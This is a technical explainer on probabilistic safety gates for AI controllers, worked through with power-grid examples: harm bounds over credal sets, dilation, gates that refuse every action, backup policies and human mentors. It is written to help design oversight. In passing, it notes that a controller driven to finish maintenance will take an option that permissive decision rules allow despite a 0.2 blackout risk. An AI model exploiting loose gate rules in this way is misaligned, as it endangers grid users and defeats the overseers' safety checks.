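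Engineers can get such data by recording the monitor's readings without passing them to the gate. The gate keeps using 0.01, which is justified as a limit on the average risk that the owners had already accepted, but not as a limit on the risk after any particular alarm. Meanwhile, the log shows how often harm follows each reading. If harm follows 1 per cent of alarms, the engineers need to observe about 1,700 alarms and 17 accidents before a standard 95 per cent upper limit on the rate falls to 0.015. That many accidents may be acceptable if they are dropped packages or brief service faults. Nobody can run such a trial with regional blackouts, so the case for keeping the old bound there has to rest on knowledge of how the monitor works, or on accidents in a simulator that the engineers have good reason to trust.

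## Setting the gate so that it does not refuse every action

A gate refuses everything when even the safest available action has a harm bound above the threshold. If τ is the threshold and a is an action, the condition is

min over a of U(H | e, a) > τ

Doing nothing counts as an action here, because a blackout can happen while the controller is idle. The gate will not refuse every action if at least one has a low enough harm bound, so engineers don't have to tighten every bound.

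In the bandit experiment of *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an episode ended when the guardrail refused every arm. A power grid, however, keeps running after the gate refuses every action. The controller then does nothing by default, even though the gate has just rejected doing nothing as too dangerous. The designer has to decide in advance what the system should do in that case.

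### Finding which models set the bound

When the gate refuses every action, engineers can often find the cause by recording which model gives each action its highest probability of harm. They then repeat the calculation without that model, without the latest reading, and for one step instead of the whole plan.

| Pattern | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same model sets the bound after every reading, and an action passes without it | Grid model C gives 0.2, the others at most 0.001 | A few extreme models |
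| The model that sets the bound changes with the reading, and the bound was acceptable before it | One monitor model gives 0.02 after an alarm, another gives 0.02 after silence, and each averages 0.01 | Dilation |
| Each step passes alone, but the plan fails | A risk of 0.0001 a step comes to about 0.095 over 1,000 steps | A long horizon |

Engineers can use an extreme model to decide what to inspect. For model C, a technician can check the settings of the protective relay. The gate would open without model C, but that is not evidence against model C.

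In a contamination set, the worst member changes with every reading, so engineers will see the pattern associated with dilation even if the readings are unrelated to harm.

A gate can also refuse every action because different actions are dangerous in different models. Suppose one of two breakers is faulty and nobody knows which. In every model one of the breakers is safe, but each breaker is dangerous in some model, so the gate refuses both. A test that identifies the faulty breaker would let the gate allow the other one. This differs from dilation, where the observation itself causes the problem by widening the harm bounds.

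### A small risk repeated a thousand times

Suppose the people responsible for a system tolerate a 1 per cent probability of harm over 1,000 steps. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). If every step has the same limit, the total therefore stays within 1 per cent when the probability of harm at each step is at most 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001.

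In a density-ratio set with k = 11, the bounds for rare harms are 11 times the nominal risk, so a step passes only if its nominal risk is below about 0.0000009. The nominal risk of 0.0001 in the earlier examples is about 110 times too high. A contamination set with ε = 0.001 is worse because every bound is at least 0.001, so the gate refuses even a step with no nominal risk.

The union bound is only slightly stricter here than assuming that harm at each step is independent of harm at the others, which would raise the limit from 0.00001 to 0.00001005. Dividing the allowance equally, however, can leave much of it unused. If 990 routine steps have bounds of 0.000001 each, they use about 0.001 of the allowance, which leaves about 0.0009 for each of the other ten. A gate that keeps a running total could therefore approve ten steps that an equal division would block. But a controller that takes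 its risky steps early may use up the allowance, and the gate then refuses everything until the period ends.

Adding up the bounds can waste far more when the models disagree about *when* harm will happen. Imagine 1,000 models, each of which predicts harm with probability 0.01 at a different step and no harm at any other. The bound for every step is 0.01, and the bounds add up to 10, which is vacuous. Yet the whole plan has a harm probability of 0.01 in every model. In general, with H_t for harm at step t,

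sup over P of [ sum over t of P(H_t) ] ≤ sum over t of [ sup over P of P(H_t) ]

The left-hand side adds the risks within each model and then takes the worst total. A gate that works this way has to evaluate a complete plan, and its guarantee fails if the controller departs from the plan.

Dalrymple asked for guarantees over a finite horizon, which avoids the impossible task of limiting the total risk of a system that runs forever. A shorter horizon allows more risk at each step only because the total limit covers less time. A system with a 1 per cent risk of causing harm each week has about a 41 per cent chance of causing harm within a year.

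### Letting the worst model change at every step

*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) credits the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider with introducing *rectangularity* in 2003, as a restriction on credal sets that guarantees dynamic consistency. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by taking the probabilities of the first reading from one member and the probabilities of what follows each reading from any other members.

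The monitor's credal set is not rectangular. Making it rectangular adds a model that gives harm a probability of 0.02 whichever reading the monitor gives, which no original model did. The harm bound is then 0.02 both before and after the monitor reports. This removes the dilation only by loosening the initial bound, so a gate at 0.015 now refuses the action before anyone looks at the monitor.

This happens with any rectangular set. Before a reading, its upper probability of harm is the largest average of the upper probabilities after each possible reading, so the later values can't all exceed the earlier one. The engineers gain consistency by accepting the wider bound in advance. If the monitor had 100 equally likely readings, the rectangular set would be vacuous before the first reading.

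Engineers use the same idea in *Markov decision processes*, models in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A *robust* Markov decision process has a set of such models, and a policy is judged by its worst result across the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also considers an imaginary adversary who can choose a new model at every step. If the adversary moves after seeing the state and the action, the worst result for a fixed policy equals the worst result from one unchanging model in a larger set. That set is the smallest one that contains the original and lets the probabilities for each state and action vary separately.

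An adversary that can change the model between steps can make learning impossible. Suppose a controller must send power through one of two relays at each of 1,000 steps, and the faulty relay causes a brief outage whenever it is used. If the same relay is faulty throughout, the controller suffers at most one outage before it knows which relay to avoid. If the fault can move before each choice, the controller can do no better than toss a coin, and it should expect 500 outages. If the fault can move after each choice, there may be 1,000. Grand-Clément analyses a problem with the same structure, in which the best policy against a fixed model uses the first result, while a policy without memory is good enough against a changing model.

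Whether a rectangular set is too cautious therefore depends on the hazard. An attacker may be able to change tactics at every step, but a misconfigured relay stays misconfigured until somebody repairs it, so a bound that lets the fault change from step to step overstates the danger. Intermediate sets limit how often a model can depart from the nominal one, and Grand-Clément covers a version called "lightning does not strike twice". For example, if the risk is normally 0.000001 a step but can reach 0.001 on up to five of 1,000 steps, the total is at most about 0.006. Without the limit of five, the risk could be 0.001 at every step, and the union bound would reach 1.

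Rectangular sets are also popular because they are easier to compute with. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy can be NP-hard with only two models. With a rectangular set, a computer can work backwards one step at a time and choose the worst probabilities separately for each state. A designer may therefore end up with a rectangular set because it is the software's default, without having decided that the worst model should be free to change.

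### Dilation in trees built from local models

Rectangularity prevents dilation only for the order of events that the engineers used to build the set. They usually describe a sensor by how its readings depend on the hidden state of the equipment, but a gate has to work in the opposite direction, from the readings to the state.

Suppose a relay is faulty with probability exactly 0.01, and ten indicator lights report on it. Each light comes on with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 if the relay is faulty, and with a probability in the same range if it is sound. The engineers let these probabilities vary separately and treat the lights as independent once the relay's state is known. Any single reading can then be up to 1.5 times as likely under a fault as without one. After one reading, on or off, the probability of a fault ranges from 0.0067 to 0.0149. After two it can be as high as 0.022,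 and after all ten it ranges from about 0.0002 to 0.37, whatever pattern the lights show.

This is a small *imprecise Markov tree*, a branching diagram in which each variable has its own credal set that depends only on the variable above it. *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (De Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) gives an exact method for updating such trees in time proportional to the number of variables. The method assumes epistemic irrelevance, which is weaker than the usual assumption of independence in every model. This weaker assumption does not change predictions forward from the observed variables, but it can make inferences back towards the root less precise. The paper also links dilation to the failure of some rules that ordinary networks use to show that one variable is irrelevant to another.

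The engineers in the relay example can prevent dilation by specifying more about the lights. If they know that each light behaves the same way whether or not the relay is faulty, they can use one unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for both cases. The probability of a fault then stays at 0.01. But a fully rectangular set does not allow this link between the two cases, so software that assumes rectangularity may discard the information that prevents dilation.

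### How loose the bounds are in practice

In an *interval Markov decision process*, each transition between states has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one from recorded data and makes the intervals wide enough to contain the true model with a stated probability. It then uses the worst-case probabilities to compute a *shield*, which is another word for a gate. This resembles the harm bound in the earlier sections, except that the uncertainty comes from a limited sample.

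In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) measured how cautious such models are by comparing the guaranteed probability of success with the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs from each of 100 starting points. Success meant reaching a target while avoiding unsafe areas in the vehicle tests, and keeping every room within a safe temperature range for 15 steps in the heating tests. They also tested a *set-valued* model, which gives a known probability to a cluster of states and lets the adversary choose a state within it.

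| Test | Guaranteed by interval model | Guaranteed by set-valued model | Simulated success, interval and set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, noise split into 37 regions | 0.048 | 0.411 | 0.866 and 0.913 |
| Vehicle, noise split into 101 regions | 0.479 | 0.707 | 0.880 and 0.909 |
| Heating, two rooms | 0.974 | 0.989 | 1.000 and 1.000 |
| Heating, four rooms | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.000 and 1.000 |

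A gate that allowed at most a 0.01 probability of failure would refuse in all four tests with either model. In the four-room test, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.143 with the interval model and 0.025 with the set-valued model, although the simulated failure rate rounds to zero.

The interval model is looser because it limits the probability of each region separately. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the noise always pushes the system into one of two regions. The interval model still includes a distribution that gives both regions probability zero, because either region's probability could be zero on its own. The set-valued model excludes that distribution because it requires the two regions together to have a probability of at least a fifth.

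Gracia and Lahijanian knew the equations of motion and the noise distribution, so most of this width came from approximation error rather than ignorance about the world. Finer modelling reduced it in the vehicle tests, but more computation would not show whether somebody had misconfigured a relay. Engineers whose gate refuses every action should therefore refine the calculation before they change the threshold or drop any models.

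Bounds learned from data also loosen as the model grows. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that interval guarantees became substantially more conservative in a larger version of a grid-world test, which it attributes to the permitted chance of error having to cover more transitions. Spreading the same data over more transitions widens the intervals even more. Suppose a million observations are split evenly between transitions, and the intervals are calculated with a standard method (Hoeffding's inequality) at 95 per cent confidence overall. With 100 transitions, each interval is about ±0.02. With 100,000 transitions, each has only ten observations and an interval of about ±0.87.

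The paper's own method derives a guarantee from complete runs of the policy, and its bounds stayed close to the observed results in both versions. The rarer the harm, the more runs this takes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that harm happens in fewer than one in 100 runs takes about 300 runs without harm, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Engineers can do these runs in a simulator, but the guarantee then depends on how accurately the simulator represents the real environment.

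### Measuring harm against doing nothing

The absolute probability of harm is a poor measure of an action's risk when most of the danger is unrelated to the action. Suppose a blackout has a background probability of 0.001 in one model and 0.2 in another, and the proposed action adds 0.0005 in both.

| Model | Harm if the system does nothing | Harm if it acts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
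| Stormy | 0.2 | 0.2005 | 0.0005 |

The absolute bound is 0.2005, so a gate at 0.01 refuses the action. It also refuses to do nothing, since the bound for that is 0.2. A gate that limits the *added* risk can use

sup over P of [ P(H | act) − P(H | do nothing) ]

which is 0.0005. If the people responsible accept an added risk of 0.001, the action passes.

The subtraction has to happen inside each model. An engineer who instead subtracts the lowest background risk from the highest risk of acting gets 0.2005 − 0.001 = 0.1995, which is the risk of acting in a storm minus the risk of doing nothing on a calm day. Subtracting one upper bound from the other gives the right answer here, but only by luck. If the action added 0.1 in the calm model and 0.0005 in the stormy one, the upper bounds would still be 0.2005 and 0.2. Their difference would be 0.0005, even though the action could add a risk of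 0.1.

Comparing within models also removes dilation that affects only the background risk. If a reading widens the range of background probabilities of a blackout, but the action adds 0.0005 to that probability in every model after every reading, the bound on the added risk stays at 0.0005.

### Added risk and counterfactual harm

Dalrymple's specification for ARIA uses a different quantity. In his example, the controller must keep low the probability that it injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing and everything unknown had turned out the same way. This differs from the added probability of harm when an action prevents some harms and causes others. Suppose rerouting power prevents a blackout in the east with probability 0.05 and causes one in the west with probability 0.05, never both at once. The added probability of a blackout is zero, but the counterfactual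 probability that the controller causes one is 0.05, because that measure does not subtract the blackouts prevented in the east.

The two quantities are related by

P(harm only if the system acts) = P(H | act) − P(H | do nothing) + P(harm only if it does nothing)

The last term depends on how the two outcomes are related, and nobody can observe both in the same situation. In the stormy model, the 0.2005 probability of harm from acting might include all the cases that would have gone wrong anyway, or none of them. The counterfactual probability can therefore be anything from 0.0005 to 0.2005, so without further assumptions its upper bound is no lower than the absolute bound. If the engineers can show that the action never prevents a blackout, the last term is zero and the bound falls to 0.0005. Ammann's version of the specification bounds harmful outcomes "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual",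 which could mean either quantity.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculated intervals for counterfactual probabilities with and without two general assumptions about causes. The assumptions excluded some implausible answers but did not significantly narrow the intervals. A designer who wants a tight counterfactual bound will probably need detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

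Loose intervals don't always lead to worse decisions, though. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) compared tight lower bounds on counterfactual probabilities with conservative ones that are quicker to calculate. The conservative bounds had little effect on the resulting policies. That is encouraging for a system that ranks actions, since looseness may affect them all similarly. It is less reassuring for a gate with a fixed threshold, because a loose bound can cross the threshold even if the ranking stays the same.

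### When doing nothing is a bad baseline

Comparing an action with doing nothing works badly if doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose a controller runs a ventilator, and stopping the ventilator would kill the patient with probability 0.9. A setting that kills the patient with probability 0.5 lowers the risk by 0.4 compared with stopping, so a gate that tests only for added risk would approve it, even if another setting carries a risk of 0.001. In such cases the engineers need a baseline that somebody would choose, such as the standard treatment.

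The controller can also make the baseline worse. If the gate compares each step with doing nothing from then on, the baseline includes the danger that earlier steps created. A thousand steps that each add 0.0005 would all pass a limit of 0.001, but together they could add as much as 0.5. The gate can prevent this by comparing every step with what would have happened if the controller had been absent since the start of the plan, but that estimate becomes more speculative as the plan goes on.

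A baseline also doesn't help if the uncertainty is about the action's own effect. In grid model C, the misconfigured relay cuts off the district only when the controller takes the neighbouring line out of service. The background risk is close to zero, so the added risk is still about 0.2. Subtracting a baseline also barely changes the alarmist model's prediction about switching out line 7. Engineers can test whether a baseline would help by comparing the range of added risk across the models with the range of absolute risk. If the two ranges are about equally wide, the baseline won't help.

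### Choosing an action instead of vetoing actions

Decision theorists have proposed rules that compare the options with each other using a credal set. When the list of options is finite, these rules always leave at least one, so they can't rule out every option. They require a loss for each outcome as well as a probability.

Suppose a blackout causes a loss of 100 and postponing the line maintenance causes a loss of 1. A third option is to do the maintenance with a repair crew standing by, which costs money but makes a blackout less damaging.

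| Option | Expected loss in model A | Expected loss in model C |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.01 | 20 |
| Go ahead with a crew | 0.6 | 15 |
| Postpone | 1 | 1 |

The worst-case rule selects postponing. An option is *E-admissible*, a term from Isaac Levi, if it is best under at least one member of the credal set. Going ahead without the crew is best under model A and postponing is best under model C, so both are E-admissible. Using the crew is not E-admissible, because it is not best under either model or any mixture of them. *Maximality*, which Peter Walley favoured, rejects an option only if some other single option is better under every member. It also keeps using the crew, because going ahead without the crew is worse than that under model C and postponing is worse than that under model A. All three options therefore remain. The largest regret is 19 for going ahead without the crew, 14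 for using the crew and 0.99 for postponing, so the regret rule also selects postponing.

E-admissibility and maximality are too permissive to replace a gate. Both allow the controller to go ahead with the maintenance even though model C gives a blackout a probability of 0.2, and a controller whose goal is to get the maintenance done will take that option. A single optimistic model can make a dangerous action admissible, just as a single alarmist model can make a threshold gate refuse a safe one. The two rules work better for narrowing a list of actions before a person makes the final choice.

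They do avoid some of the trouble with dilation. For the patient from the previous section, having the operation and declining it are both E-admissible after either test result, so she may keep to her original plan.

A designer can keep the worst-case rule in the background-risk example. If the action is worth 1 and a blackout is a loss of 100, acting lowers the expected loss by 0.95 in both models. Acting is then the better choice under every rule described here, including the worst-case rule, where the worst expected loss is 19.05 for acting and 20 for not acting. The gate refused every action because it applied a fixed threshold to the absolute risk. The designer could instead allow, for instance, any action whose harm bound is at most twice the smallest one available. This gate always allows at least one action, but it no longer guarantees that the probability of harm is below any particular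 figure.

### Backup policies and human mentors

The certified backup policy in Dalrymple's plan keeps the gate from refusing every action by adding an option whose harm bound is always below the threshold. For a power grid, the backup policy might restore every line to service and disconnect some customers if the load is still too high.

The backup has to remain available after each action, so before approving an action, the gate should check the action followed by the backup. If the backup has a harm bound of 0.002 from every state the action can lead to, and the limit for the whole sequence is 0.01, the gate can approve an action with a bound of up to 0.008. It should refuse an action that is harmless in itself but leads to a state where the backup no longer works.

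Dilation can also rule out the backup. The backup's harm bound may be 0.002 before a reading but exceed the threshold after every possible reading, which would leave the system with nothing to fall back on. The certificate therefore needs to cover the backup after any reading the system might receive. This may be feasible for a simple policy that relies on a few well-understood devices. It is impossible if some model in the set gives every option a high probability of harm, such as a background risk of 0.2 that the backup does nothing to prevent.

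When no automatic policy is good enough and the gate refuses every action, the system can ask a human mentor what to do. If a controller proposed 1,000 actions a day and the gate refused 2 per cent of them, the mentor would get 20 questions, which one engineer could probably answer. If the gate refused 90 per cent, the mentor would get 900 questions and would have to approve actions without much thought or do the whole job herself.

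The mentor's actions also provide evidence that the system cannot collect while the gate is closed. If she switches out line 7 and nothing happens, that rules out the model that predicted a blackout with certainty. Models that give a blackout a lower probability take longer to reject. At a standard 5 per cent level, it takes 14 attempts without a blackout to reject a model that predicts one time in five, and 299 to reject a model that predicts one time in 100. The engineers also need an update rule that can drop models, because the generalized Bayes rule would keep both of these.

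However, an experienced engineer may switch out line 7 only on mild days when the load is low, and her record is then weak evidence about a controller that might do it in a heatwave. She also takes the risk that the gate would not let the system take, so somebody has to judge that risk acceptable without a bound that shows it is.

### Narrower domains and higher thresholds

Restricting the system to a narrow domain can justify removing extreme models. For example, the harm bound for a warehouse robot that works behind a fence doesn't have to allow for children getting in its way. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications included that the problem be scientifically well understood and not too hard to measure. He also ruled out systems in which small differences in starting conditions would dominate the outcome. Meeting these criteria shortens the list of credible models and makes it more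 likely that one of them is close to the truth.

The bound does not apply once the system leaves the domain, so engineers need a separate check that the system is still inside it. Dalrymple wanted the system to monitor whether incoming data still fit the model. If that check raises too many false alarms, the system will spend much of its time on the backup policy, but if it misses real changes, the gate will approve actions based on a model that no longer applies.

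Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy, but often the worst. A threshold of 0.25 would let the line maintenance through despite model C, but it would also approve an action that every model agrees has a 0.24 probability of causing a blackout. Raising the threshold can't help if dilation has made the bound vacuous. People should decide how much risk they can accept before they see which actions would pass.

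If the harm event lumps together outcomes of very different severity, the engineers can split it, which makes a higher threshold easier to defend for the milder outcomes. The relay in model C cuts off one district, not the whole region, and for most people there the outage is a nuisance. The engineers could accept a bound of 0.25 for a short district outage and insist on 0.0001 for a regional blackout. The maintenance would then pass if every model, including C, gives a regional blackout a low enough probability. Hospitals in the district may need a stricter limit. The engineers also have to test each new harm event separately for dilation.
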